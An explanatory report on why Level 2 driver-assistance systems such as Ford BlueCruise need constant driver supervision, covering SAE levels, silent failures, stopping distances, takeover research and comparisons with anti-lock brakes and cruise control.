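# Driver supervision of Level 2 driver-assistance systems: why constant attention is required and whether extra licensing could replace it

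## What does a Level 2 system do, and what is left to the driver?

A Level 2 driver-assistance system, which engineers also call partial driving automation, steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to act at every moment. Examples include Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. With the system on, a car can cover long stretches of motorway without the driver touching the pedals or, in some models, the steering wheel. The driver still has to notice whatever the system misses and brake or steer in time.

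One suggestion is to let drivers with extra training or a special licence pay less attention. Whether that could work depends a good deal on what the system does and what it leaves to the driver.

### Adaptive cruise control plus lane centring

Most Level 2 systems combine two older functions. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has set. When a slower vehicle is ahead, it brakes or eases off the throttle to keep a chosen gap, and when the lane clears, it returns to the set speed. Lane centring steers continuously to hold the car near the middle of its lane. Either function alone leaves the driver to handle steering or speed, but using both leaves almost no physical work on a well-marked road in ordinary traffic.

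*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on two crashes of 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E cars, describes the car's hardware. A camera at the top of the windscreen detects lane lines and objects. One mid-range and four short-range radar units sit behind the bumpers. The car also has satellite positioning and a detailed map of road geometry and traffic signs. Two other sensors monitor the driver. A camera on the steering column tracks gaze and head position, and another sensor measures the small turning force, or torque, of hands on the wheel. Other makers use different hardware; Tesla's system, for example, uses cameras without radar.

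The software uses the camera image to estimate where the car sits between the two lane lines, and makes small steering corrections. It uses the radar and camera to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead, and adjusts the speed. It repeats this many times a second. Detection errors can cause steering or speed errors, which is why it matters how tasks are divided between the system and the driver.

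### Dividing up the driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, provides the usual vocabulary for describing how driving is divided between the system and the driver. SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the vehicle industry, first issued J3016 in 2014. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has since adopted J3016's levels.

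J3016 starts from the tasks that make up driving in traffic. These include steering, controlling speed, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. They also include what J3016 calls "object and event detection and response", or hazard detection and response in plainer words. Choosing the destination is not part of the driving task.

Another job, the fallback, arises only when the system breaks down or the car leaves the conditions the system can handle. Someone then has to keep driving or bring the car to a safe stop. The roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the maker designed the system are its operating conditions, which SAE calls the "operational design domain".

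The levels follow from who does which job while the system is on.

| Level | Steering | Speed control | Hazard detection and response | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1: driver assistance | System, if the driver controls speed | System, if the driver steers | Driver | Driver |
| 2: partial automation | System | System | Driver | Driver |
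| 3: conditional automation | System | System | System | Person in the driver's seat, after a takeover request |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | System |

Level 5 would look like Level 4 in this table, but without any limit on operating conditions. No Level 5 system exists yet. Level 4 driverless taxis run commercially in more than 20 cities, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's survey of the electric-car market.

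The table simplifies the Level 2 row, because a Level 2 system does detect some hazards. Otherwise it could not slow down behind a lorry. SAE International describes the system's hazard detection and response as "only limited", meaning that there are events it cannot recognise or respond to. The driver has to handle those events, and has to watch for everything because they cannot know in advance which ones the system will miss.

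SAE calls the driver's part supervision, which covers watching how the system performs, responding when it does something inappropriate, and doing the rest of the driving. In one of SAE's examples, a driver notices that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance from the car ahead in a bend, and brakes. In another, a faulty brake pulls a car to the left in stop-and-go traffic, and the driver either corrects the steering or switches the system off. In both examples, only the driver's own observation prompts the driver to act.

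Supervision also includes deciding when to turn the system on and off, which SAE leaves to the driver at Levels 1 and 2. From Level 3 up, the system must prevent its use outside the conditions it was designed for. Many Level 2 systems also enforce some of their limits, but SAE's definition does not require this.

The constant attention that a Level 2 system requires still allows brief glances away from the road. SAE acknowledges that drivers of ordinary cars look away briefly to tune a radio or read a road sign, and still check the road often enough to drive competently. But the driver must never leave the monitoring to the system, even for a minute.

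### The line between Level 2 and Level 3

In slides from 2017, SAE International described Level 3 as the "bright line" between low and high automation. A Level 3 system takes over the job of watching the road, and it detects and responds to hazards itself while it is within its operating conditions. When it approaches a limit or develops a fault, it issues a takeover request, a warning that the person in the driver's seat must resume driving. SAE expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after that warning.

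The person in a Level 3 car must therefore be receptive, which is much less demanding than supervising. SAE explains the difference with the example of a fire alarm, which people can hear and react to without having monitored it. A Level 3 user can read or watch a film, as long as they would notice the warning and could then drive. They must also stay somewhat alert to the car itself, because a burst tyre requires action even if the system doesn't request it.

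A Level 2 driver can't rely on an alarm to know when to take over. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' guide, describes the Level 2 driver as always ready to take control "with or without warning". NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* summarises Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor", while at Level 3 the system drives and the person must be available on request. Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, notes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the automation isn't required to warn of a problem, and that the human is supposed to notice it and step in. A Level 2 system can therefore fail silently, missing a hazard and giving no sign of it, while still working as its maker designed it.

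Level 2 cars do produce many chimes and messages, which may be one reason people confuse Level 2 with Level 3. Many of these alerts are reminders to put hands back on the wheel or eyes back on the road. They concern the driver's attention, so their absence doesn't show that the road ahead is clear. Even the IEA writes that drivers of advanced Level 2 cars must be ready to take control "whenever requested", which is closer to the rule for Level 3.

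Few private cars have ever been able to drive without the driver's supervision. One exception was Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 subscription service in two high-end models. According to the IEA, it worked only on certain German and American motorways, in heavy traffic and fair weather, at up to 95 km/h, and it gave drivers 10 seconds' warning to take back control. Mercedes-Benz dropped the system from its model update in early 2026 and offered a more capable Level 2 system instead, and BMW reportedly plans a similar change. Cost is part of the reason, because a system that drives without supervision needs more backup hardware. China, by contrast, granted its first local permits for two Level 3 models in 2025. Elsewhere, carmakers are mostly working on Level 2 systems that do more of the driving under supervision, so buyers of private cars will probably still have to supervise them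 for some years.

### Hands on the wheel, hands off the wheel

With a hands-required Level 2 system, the driver must keep hold of the steering wheel. A hands-free system lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but the driver must still watch the road. Both are Level 2 because SAE's definition does not mention the driver's hands.

BlueCruise offers both modes. The NTSB described how they worked in version 1.0, the software on the 2022 Mach-E. To switch on either mode, the driver must have the car centred between visible lane markings, be looking at the road ahead and be applying some force to the wheel. A camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking. Once the mode is on, the instrument panel shows an icon for that mode, and the car steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver can still nudge the wheel without switching the system off, as long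 as the car stays in its lane.

The hands-required mode works on any type of road at up to 113 mph, provided the lane meets a minimum width and the bends are not too tight. If the system detects no force on the wheel for 15 seconds, it displays a warning, and further warnings follow if the driver does nothing.

The hands-free mode works only in Blue Zones, which are limited-access highways that Ford has approved and for which the car carries a detailed map. They cover more than 130,000 miles of road in North America, according to Kelley Blue Book, a US car-buying guide. The car requires force on the wheel only when the driver switches the mode on, and then uses the camera to check where the driver is looking. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, the car returns to hands-required mode. Hands-free driving also requires a paid subscription once any free period ends. Without one, the owner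 keeps adaptive cruise control and lane centring, which together are still a hands-required Level 2 system.

What the driver must do can change several times in one trip. The NTSB recovered about ten minutes of data from a drive in San Antonio, Texas, that ended in a crash. The data ended about five and a half minutes before the crash. In that time the car moved repeatedly between manual driving, adaptive cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice it dropped from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message to hold the wheel, and both times the driver did so within two seconds. A driver who responds quickly to these messages may still not be watching the road. The investigators concluded that this driver was not watching it at the moment of the crash.

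BlueCruise also shows how loosely software can enforce operating conditions. Closed or narrowed lanes at roadworks will typically end hands-free driving, but roadworks alone or a temporary lower speed limit will not. The driver has to recognise that such a stretch calls for more caution.

### "Level 2+" and "Level 2++"

Newer systems do much more than follow a lane. With a destination set, Tesla's supervised system changes lanes, takes turns and stops at traffic lights along the route. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it after more than a year and a half of testing on a track and on public roads. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that the approval came in April 2026 and was at first valid only in the Netherlands. ArenaEV's *Tesla brings FSD Supervised to the Netherlands* adds that drivers may take their hands off the wheel in some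 cases. In explaining the approval, RDW said that a car with the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver must always remain in control.

Tesla has changed the name of Full Self-Driving to Assisted Driving in Europe, but the driver's job is the same. The old name suggested that the car could drive itself. Moon reported the change in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe* in October 2026, while Tesla was seeking approval in more countries. The Munich Eye's *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism* links the new name to years of complaints that the old one misled buyers.

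The industry now calls systems like these "Level 2+", but the label has no agreed meaning. Koopman applies it to any Level 2 system that can do more than follow a marked lane, such as turn at junctions, while the IEA reserves it for hands-free systems that navigate. "Level 2++" is even less well defined, but usually refers to a system that follows a whole route through city streets as well as on motorways. BMW's motorway assistant is one example of a Level 2+ system. According to S&P Global Mobility (2026), it allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h, changes lanes once the driver confirms with a glance, and costs a fraction as much as BMW's earlier Level 3 system.

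SAE International rejects fractional levels such as "2.5", saying they blur who is responsible for which part of the driving. This seems right, and it also applies to labels such as "2+". A reader may well take "2+" to mean that the driver is partly relieved of watching, but no SAE level works that way.

A system stays at Level 2 however well it drives, because the maker assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do. SAE accepts that outsiders could not establish the level with any set of tests. Koopman concludes that an advanced Level 2 car might be indistinguishable on the road from a driverless taxi, yet remain Level 2 because its maker holds a human responsible for safety. An owner therefore cannot judge from a month of faultless trips whether it is safe to stop watching.

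### How common Level 2 is

*Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) reports that 33.8% of vehicles from the 2023 model year had Level 2 systems, which combine steering and speed control. That was about 2.4 million of the 7.1 million vehicles built by the end of July that year. The share had been 14% for 2020 models and zero for 2016 models. The data come from PARTS, a project in which NHTSA and nine carmakers share data. The carmakers cover about 80% of the US market but do not include Tesla. The report's often-quoted figure of 54% for 2023 models is too high as a measure of Level 2 because it counts cars with lane centring, which by itself is only Level 1.

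The IEA estimates that around half of all new cars sold worldwide in 2025 could automate both steering and speed, up from less than 1% ten years earlier. Most of these cars had systems that require hands on the wheel and are meant mainly for highways. Cars with more advanced "Level 2+" systems made up 10% of 2025 sales in China and 6% in the United States. The market-research firm JATO Dynamics found Level 2 systems on 35% of new cars across the five largest European markets in 2025, up from 22% in 2022.

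All of these figures count cars that have the equipment, so they are only a rough guide to how often drivers turn it on. Ford's own data suggest that total use is rising. Kelley Blue Book reports that the company added half a million BlueCruise-equipped vehicles in 2025 and that total hands-free miles rose by 88% that year.

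## Why must the driver watch the road the whole time?

A Level 2 system can warn the driver only about problems it detects. If it does not detect a stopped car ahead, it gives no alert and keeps steering and holding its speed, so only the driver can notice the stopped car. This can happen at any point in a trip, and at motorway speed the driver has a few seconds at most to notice it in time to react.

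### Failures that produce no warning

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) distinguish limits that the software can anticipate from silent failures. When the software detects that it is approaching a limit, it can ask the driver in good time to take over. In a silent failure, whatever stops the system from driving safely also stops it from monitoring its own performance. The system may have malfunctioned, reached a limit that its software does not detect, or misclassified an object. In a 2016 crash, for example, a Tesla's system failed to identify a lorry.

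Steering can also fail without warning. If the camera loses one of the lane lines, the software may start to follow some other mark on the road. The car drifts, but because it is still following what the software takes to be the lane, the system detects no error and the instrument panel shows the same icon as before.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, describe two ways such an error can arise. The hazard may be missing from the software's picture of the road, or the software may plan a path that runs into the hazard. They think silent failures are probably more common than takeover requests in Level 2 cars, although most research on how drivers take back control has studied takeover requests.

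Some researchers use "silent failure" more narrowly. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses it only for a system that is not working as intended, and uses "system limitation" for a hazard that the maker has said the system may not handle. The distinction matters when deciding whether a car has a defect, but it makes little difference to the driver at the time, who gets no warning in either case.

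### Why engineers cannot simply remove the misses

A hazard detector works from uncertain sensor readings, so engineers must choose how much evidence should trigger braking. Requiring more evidence makes the car less likely to brake for a road sign or a bridge, but more likely to fail to brake for a real stopped vehicle. Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error, but no setting will eliminate both as long as some bridges produce much the same readings as some stopped cars.

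Stationary objects are particularly hard for radar to identify. Radar is good at measuring how fast something is approaching, which makes a moving vehicle stand out from its surroundings. But when a car is travelling at 33 metres per second, a stopped car, a sign and a bridge all approach it at that same speed, so radar can't use speed to tell them apart.

Stopped cars are also rare compared with the things a detector can mistake for them. Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs and bridges for every stopped vehicle in its lane. If its detector mistook only one in a thousand of those signs and bridges for a vehicle, the car would brake needlessly ten times for every stopped vehicle it met, and each time the car behind might run into it.

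Ford handled this trade-off in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E by designing its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, even if the sensors had detected them. Ford told the NTSB it did this because the sensors could mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles, and sudden braking without cause would affect surrounding traffic. At higher speeds, the system has to identify stopped vehicles from further away, where mistakes are more likely. From 75 mph, for example, a car braking gently at 3 m/s² needs about 186 metres to stop.

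Ford's definition of "stationary" made the rule even harder for a driver to anticipate. It covered vehicles that the sensors had never registered as moving. A car that stopped in view of the sensors would therefore not count as stationary, though it would look the same to the driver as one that had stopped before the sensors detected it.

The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was "not a crash warning or avoidance system", but did not state that above 65 mph it would not slow for a stopped car. BlueCruise's hands-free mode worked at up to 80 mph, so drivers could have their hands off the wheel at those speeds. Below 65 mph, braking still depended on the sensors identifying the object as a hazard with enough confidence.

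The Mach-E also had automatic emergency braking, a separate function that brakes when the driver does not respond adequately to a hazard ahead, but drivers could not rely on it as a backup. It needs high confidence from the radar and camera together, and Ford said it would not expect systems of that generation to reach that confidence when the car is approaching a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated happened in those conditions.

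A collision warning can come too late to replace a driver who is watching the road. Ford's warning could sound at a lower confidence level than the emergency brake required, but in one of the two crashes the software requested it only 0.2 seconds before impact. Lowering the threshold further would produce earlier warnings but also more false ones, and drivers may stop responding to a warning that is usually wrong.

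Detection is improving. A US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will require automatic emergency braking that avoids a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate, with no minimum reduction in speed, so a car could meet the standard and still hit a stopped vehicle at motorway speed.

### How many seconds the driver has

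The distance a driver needs in order to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed, t is the driver's reaction time and a is the rate at which the brakes slow the car. The first term is the distance the car covers before braking begins, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

In one of the two crashes, the Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph, or 33.4 m/s. Assume a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. Then

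d = 33.4 × 1.5 + 33.4²/(2 × 7) ≈ 50 + 80 = 130 metres

At that speed the car covers 130 metres in 3.9 seconds. A driver who notices the stopped car when it is less than 130 metres away cannot stop in time. Steering around it may take less distance, but the next lane must be free, and a driver who hasn't been watching won't know whether it is.

The car travels 167 metres while the driver looks away for five seconds. A look that long is realistic, because BlueCruise gave its first distraction alert only after the driver had looked away continuously for five seconds. If the driver looks down when the stopped car is 250 metres ahead, it is only 83 metres ahead when they look up. Their car travels another 50 metres before they react, brakes over the remaining 33, and hits the stopped car at about 57 mph.

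Other reasonable assumptions change the answer by about a second. The NTSB uses 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², as a typical braking rate for a car like the Mach-E on a dry, level road. That reduces the distance to 107 metres, or 3.2 seconds of travel. With the original braking rate and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the driver needs 163 metres, or 4.9 seconds of travel.

How long a driver can look away depends on how far ahead they can see. At the San Antonio crash site the view was clear for 1,300 feet, about 12 seconds of travel, so an attentive driver would have had about eight seconds to spare. At the Philadelphia site, on a bend, the stopped car would have been visible for about five seconds at 71 mph, which leaves just over one second on the same assumptions as before. On a straight road, a lorry ahead can shorten the view in the same way at any moment.

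A long look away may also slow the driver's reaction after looking back. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which people drove manually and sometimes looked at a display inside the car. A hazard appeared only after they had looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds before a collision would have occurred. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and nobody crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds on average and crashed more often. The 1.5-second reaction time in the calculation is therefore probably too short for a driver who has just looked up after five seconds.

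### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have often measured takeover time, though mostly for Level 3 systems. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines it as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The review cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019) in which the average across studies was 2.72 seconds, with individual study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Tests in real cars from four manufacturers gave a shorter average of 1.14 seconds.

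The average takeover time also doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers are. Most drivers take over fairly quickly, but a minority are much slower, and they are the most likely to crash. The hazard makes a difference too. In a simulator experiment in *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than a crash scene on the road did, and the type of hazard mattered more than whether the driver was busy with another task.

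Fewer studies cover silent failures, in which the system gives no warning. The table compares some of their results with times measured after a takeover request. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* summarises two of the silent-failure experiments.

| Situation | Warning | Average response time | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent takeover, younger drivers, light traffic | Sound | 2.58 s | Liang and colleagues |
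| The same, heavy traffic | Sound | 3.52 s | Liang and colleagues |
| Non-urgent takeover while reading, younger drivers | Sound and display | 3.61 s | Liang and colleagues |
| The same, older drivers | Sound and display | 4.33 s | Liang and colleagues |
| Critical and obvious steering failure | None, or display only | About 1–2 s | Mole and colleagues |
| Crosswind pushes the car out of its lane | None | 1.27 s (0.69 s in manual driving) | *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions* |
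| Car ahead brakes and the system does not respond | None | 1.0–1.5 s slower than in manual driving | *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions* |

The two sets of times measure different things, so the better times without a warning don't show that drivers do better without one. In a Level 3 experiment, timing starts when the car warns the driver, who has often been reading or watching a video. In the steering experiments without a warning, timing starts when the car visibly leaves its path, and the driver's task is to watch for exactly that. In Mole and colleagues' own experiment, the steering went wrong in every 15-second trial, though sometimes only slightly. On a real road, a driver may go months without seeing the system miss anything.

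The more useful comparison is how often drivers fail to act in time. A takeover request draws the driver's attention and tells them that they need to act. At Level 2 the driver has to notice the problem and realize they need to act without that help, and some never do. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites an experiment in which the automation switched itself off without warning and 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane.

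*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports two test-track experiments that show the difference a warning can make. In the first, 76 people each supervised a car for 30 minutes while it followed another at up to 70 km/h. A human driver, hidden from the participant in the back seat, simulated the automation. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres ahead, and the test car neither braked nor gave a warning. By the formula above, stopping from 70 km/h takes 56 metres with a 1.5-second reaction, so a prompt driver could narrowly avoid the object by braking alone.

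*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), the first published account of the experiment, reports that 21 of the 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. Pipkorn and colleagues add that 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them beforehand that it might not. These drivers saw the hazard but did not realise in time that they had to deal with it themselves.

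In Pipkorn's second experiment, the car drove without supervision and issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard came into view. Every driver took over, none crashed, and they drove about as well as they did after a period of manual driving. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the signal, because the early request also gave drivers more time. But a Level 3 system is supposed to provide both the signal and the time, while a Level 2 system doesn't have to provide either. Good results from Level 3 experiments are therefore weak evidence of how safely a Level 2 driver could look away.

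More recent experiments support this. Wang and colleagues put 48 drivers through six silent failures each in a simulator, after a practice run that included one. The hazard, or a clue to it such as a parked van, was visible at least eight seconds ahead. Drivers still failed to take over in 14.5% of cases, and the average takeover came only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. They did worse at night and when the hazard was hidden at first. Three-quarters of the drivers even had a display that showed what the system had detected, what it planned to do, or both. The true results might be worse, since the simulator counted any clear steering or braking as a success without checking whether the car would have missed the hazard.

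Drivers also seem to act later when they are only supervising. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive through a simulated town at 30 mph. When driving manually, most of them responded before a potential hazard, such as a pedestrian walking towards the kerb, became an actual one. With the hands-off system on, they tended to wait until the hazard was actual, even though the researchers had told them that the system could not respond to any hazard.

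The danger can continue after the driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied recordings from real roads, including 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the lowest point came about 1.2 seconds after disengagement on average. The recordings include only cases where the driver took over, so they can't show how often drivers missed a hazard altogether. But they suggest that drivers need some time to spare after they start braking.

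### Could drivers learn when to look up?

Drivers could handle some failures without constant attention if they learned where a system struggles and paid full attention there. They can see signs for road works well before the lanes narrow, and they can see when lane lines are wearing thin. A driver who knows that lane centring depends on painted lines can take over before they run out. Koopman argues that drivers can manage limits of this kind if the limits are clear-cut. If a system isn't designed to detect traffic lights, the driver knows to stop at every red light. A system that stops at most red lights but not all is arguably more dangerous.

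Even foreseeable limits tend to be vague, though. Koopman asks how worn a lane line has to be before the camera can no longer detect it, and how thick a haze has to be before it counts as fog. The driver can see the line and the haze but not the point at which the system can no longer handle them. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) similarly criticizes SAE's definition of Level 2, which leaves the driver to decide when to disengage the system. Much of what the driver needs to know to make that decision is hidden inside the system.

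Other failures come without warning. A car may have broken down on an open motorway, the vehicle in front may swerve and reveal something in the lane, or the camera may lock on to the wrong line. The system may also swerve or accelerate suddenly, and Koopman thinks even a professional driver would struggle to correct the worst cases. He regards those as design defects for which nobody should blame the driver. Constant attention is necessary at Level 2, but it will not prevent every crash.

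Knowing more about the system doesn't solve the problem either. A Mach-E driver who had known about the 65 mph rule would have known to look out for stationary vehicles above that speed. But a stationary vehicle can turn up anywhere, at any time, so they would still have had to look out for one all the time.

Looking away only on quiet stretches of road isn't safe, because that is where drivers least expect a stopped car. Quick glances at the road aren't a good substitute for watching it either. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. To look up only when necessary, a driver would need a car that can give a dependable signal in time and drive itself until then, which would make it a Level 3 car.

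### Does a system that rarely fails need less watching?

Another objection, that watching matters less as systems improve, is partly right. If a system misses half as many hazards, the same amount of inattention should lead to about half as many crashes. But a lower miss rate only reduces how often the driver has to step in. When a driver at 75 mph does have to step in, they still have the same 3.9 seconds.

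Rare failures also add up across many cars. Suppose a system misses one serious hazard every 10,000 miles, each car covers 10,000 miles a year with the system on, and drivers look away a tenth of that time. Each driver would then face a missed hazard while looking away about once in ten years, but among a million such cars it would happen about 100,000 times a year. Not all of these would end in a crash, but the number is too large to ignore. Drivers may also look away more than a tenth of the time, because people tend to watch less as a system becomes more reliable.

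A month without a miss proves little. If the system averages one miss per 10,000 miles, a driver who covers 1,000 miles in a month has about a 90% chance of seeing none. After a year at that mileage, about 30% of drivers would still have seen none, and might reasonably conclude that their car never makes this mistake.

A system could eventually become as safe alone as with an attentive driver, and watching it would then add little. Showing that would take evidence from far more driving than any one owner does. The maker would also have to be ready to say that the car can handle hazards without supervision. A maker that sells a system as Level 2 is saying that the car still needs a driver to supervise it.

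## How does Level 2 differ from cruise control, lane-keeping and anti-lock brakes?

Drivers needed no new licence to use anti-lock brakes, cruise control or lane-keeping, so, the argument goes, they need none for a Level 2 system either. The argument has some force, because most Level 2 systems combine adaptive cruise control and lane centring, both of which drivers could already use without taking a test.

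The comparison works only if the older aids left the driver with a similar job. Some act for a second or two, and only in an emergency, while others run for hours. They also differ in how soon a driver who looks away discovers the mistake.

### What each aid takes over

| Aid | What it takes over | For how long | Who detects hazards | If the driver looks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | Fine control of brake pressure | A few seconds, during hard braking | Driver | No help: they do nothing until the driver brakes |
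| Automatic emergency braking | Braking when a crash is close | A second or two, rarely | Driver, with the system as a backup | The car may brake late or not at all |
| Plain cruise control | Holding a set speed | Minutes to hours | Driver | The car drifts out of its lane and does not slow for traffic |
| Adaptive cruise control | Speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead | Minutes to hours | Driver; the system responds to some vehicles | The car drifts out of its lane but usually slows for traffic |
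| Lane-keeping assistance | A brief steering correction at the lane edge | About a second at a time | Driver | The car may steer itself back, but the driver still controls the speed |
| Lane centring alone | Continuous steering within the lane | Minutes to hours | Driver | The car usually stays in its lane, but the driver still controls the speed |
| Level 2 system | Continuous steering and speed control | Minutes to hours | Driver; the system responds to some hazards | The car usually carries on normally until it meets something the system misses |

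The driver is responsible for detecting hazards in every row, so the aids look much the same in law and in the manuals. They differ in the last column. If the driver stops watching, a car with most of these aids soon drifts or slows down, while a car with a Level 2 system usually goes on driving well.

### How anti-lock brakes work

Anti-lock brakes have the longest record of these aids and are the furthest from Level 2. They keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. Kahane and Dang (2009) explain in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, an evaluation for NHTSA, that the average driver in an emergency presses the pedal too hard and locks the wheels. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead and the driver cannot steer it, and if the rear wheels lock, the car can spin.

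Anti-lock brakes use a sensor at each wheel to detect when that wheel is about to stop turning. The system then releases the brake on that wheel, lets it start rolling again and reapplies the brake. It repeats this many times a second while the driver keeps pressing the pedal. This keeps the braking force close to the most the tyre can deliver without locking, and the driver can still steer.

Anti-lock brakes start working only after the driver has braked. They don't detect stopped cars or pedestrians, so a driver who looks away from the road gets no help from them and has no reason to expect any.

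NHTSA ran 494 straight-line stops on a test track with four-wheel anti-lock brakes switched on, over surfaces from dry concrete to gravel, and the car never swung around. The brakes shortened the typical stop by 5% on dry concrete and 14% on wet asphalt or concrete. On gravel they lengthened it by 28%, because locked wheels dig in and push up a wedge of stones that helps slow the car. Expert drivers did all the testing, and they knew what to expect.

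### The crash record was disappointing

Ordinary drivers benefited much less from the same brakes. Some of the evidence comes from NHTSA's first study of fatal crashes in cars with anti-lock brakes, which compared the last two model years without the brakes to the first two with them, for the same models. The two groups of cars may have covered different distances, so the study divided the number of fatal run-off-road crashes in each group by the number of fatal crashes that the brakes should hardly affect, in this case collisions between vehicles on dry roads.

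Without anti-lock brakes: 431 / 1,021 = 0.422

With anti-lock brakes: 463 / 858 = 0.540

The second ratio is 28% higher than the first, meaning that cars with anti-lock brakes had more fatal run-off-road crashes relative to their other crashes. Fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads fell by 24% and fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, trains or animals fell by 27%, but the overall effect on fatal crashes was near zero.

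Kahane and Dang repeated the analysis with data from 1995 to 2007. Anti-lock brakes still had almost no overall effect on fatal crashes, which fell by 1% in cars and rose by 1% in light trucks and vans. Neither change was distinguishable from chance. Fatal run-off-road crashes in cars rose by 9%, and by 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads, where the brakes are most likely to activate. The brakes did reduce the total number of crashes, fatal and non-fatal, by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks and vans. The biggest gain was on slippery roads, where cars with anti-lock brakes caused 37% fewer collisions with other vehicles.

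Nobody has fully explained the rise in run-off-road crashes. NHTSA investigated several possible causes, including hardware faults, panic steering by drivers who could now steer while braking, and more aggressive driving. It found little evidence for any explanation except that owners at first did not know how to use anti-lock brakes.

Electronic stability control later offset this harm. It brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, and it can act even if the driver does nothing. NHTSA's 2007 evaluation found that it cut fatal run-off-road crashes in cars by 36%. It therefore did more to prevent these crashes than anti-lock brakes, without requiring even the small amount of skill that they need from the driver.

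### Drivers who pumped the pedal

The correct technique with anti-lock brakes is to press hard and keep pressing. In advice to motorists, the State of Oregon acknowledged that most experienced drivers had been taught to pump the brakes on slippery roads, and explained that the system does the pumping for them, up to 15 times a second. A driver who also pumps the pedal keeps releasing the pressure that the system needs.

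Anti-lock brakes make a noise and shake the pedal when they are working, which can alarm a driver who has never felt it before. In a telephone survey of about 3,500 US households that NHTSA commissioned in early 1999, 87% of respondents had heard of anti-lock brakes (Mazzae, Garrott and Snyder, 2001, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 2*). Only 31% knew that the system acts only when a wheel is starting to skid, and only about a third thought the pedal vibration was normal. Some drivers might therefore have taken their foot off the brake just as the system began to help them.

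According to *Driver experience antilock brake systems*, more than half of the owners surveyed in North Carolina and 40% in Wisconsin described the wrong way to brake in an emergency on a slippery road. In North Carolina, 62% said they had never used the anti-lock feature, so they had had no chance to learn by doing.

From 1995, NHTSA, carmakers, brake suppliers and insurers tried to correct this with a public campaign, using slogans such as "Stomp, stay, and steer". The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was 28% before the campaign and 9% in the years after. Kahane and Dang think better understanding may account for much of the difference, but they can't separate the campaign's effect from that of more people getting used to the brakes over time.

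Drivers who know the rule may not follow it in an emergency. *Anti-lock brake systems* (1997) examined low-cost training partly because its researchers believed that some drivers go back to pumping the brakes when they have to brake hard. In one track experiment, drivers who had read a pamphlet used the right technique in a straight-line stop and stopped 35 feet sooner on average than drivers who hadn't read it. But they did no better when braking in a curve or when a block of Styrofoam suddenly appeared in front of them.

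NHTSA got a similar result on a dry test track. About 15 minutes into what drivers thought was a study of normal driving, experimenters pushed a flat Styrofoam car into their path. All the drivers had practised braking beforehand, and those with anti-lock brakes had been told how to use them. Even so, 69% of all drivers didn't brake hard enough to activate the anti-lock system or, in cars without one, to lock the wheels. On a wet track, where much less force is needed, 97% of drivers activated the system, and it significantly reduced crashes.

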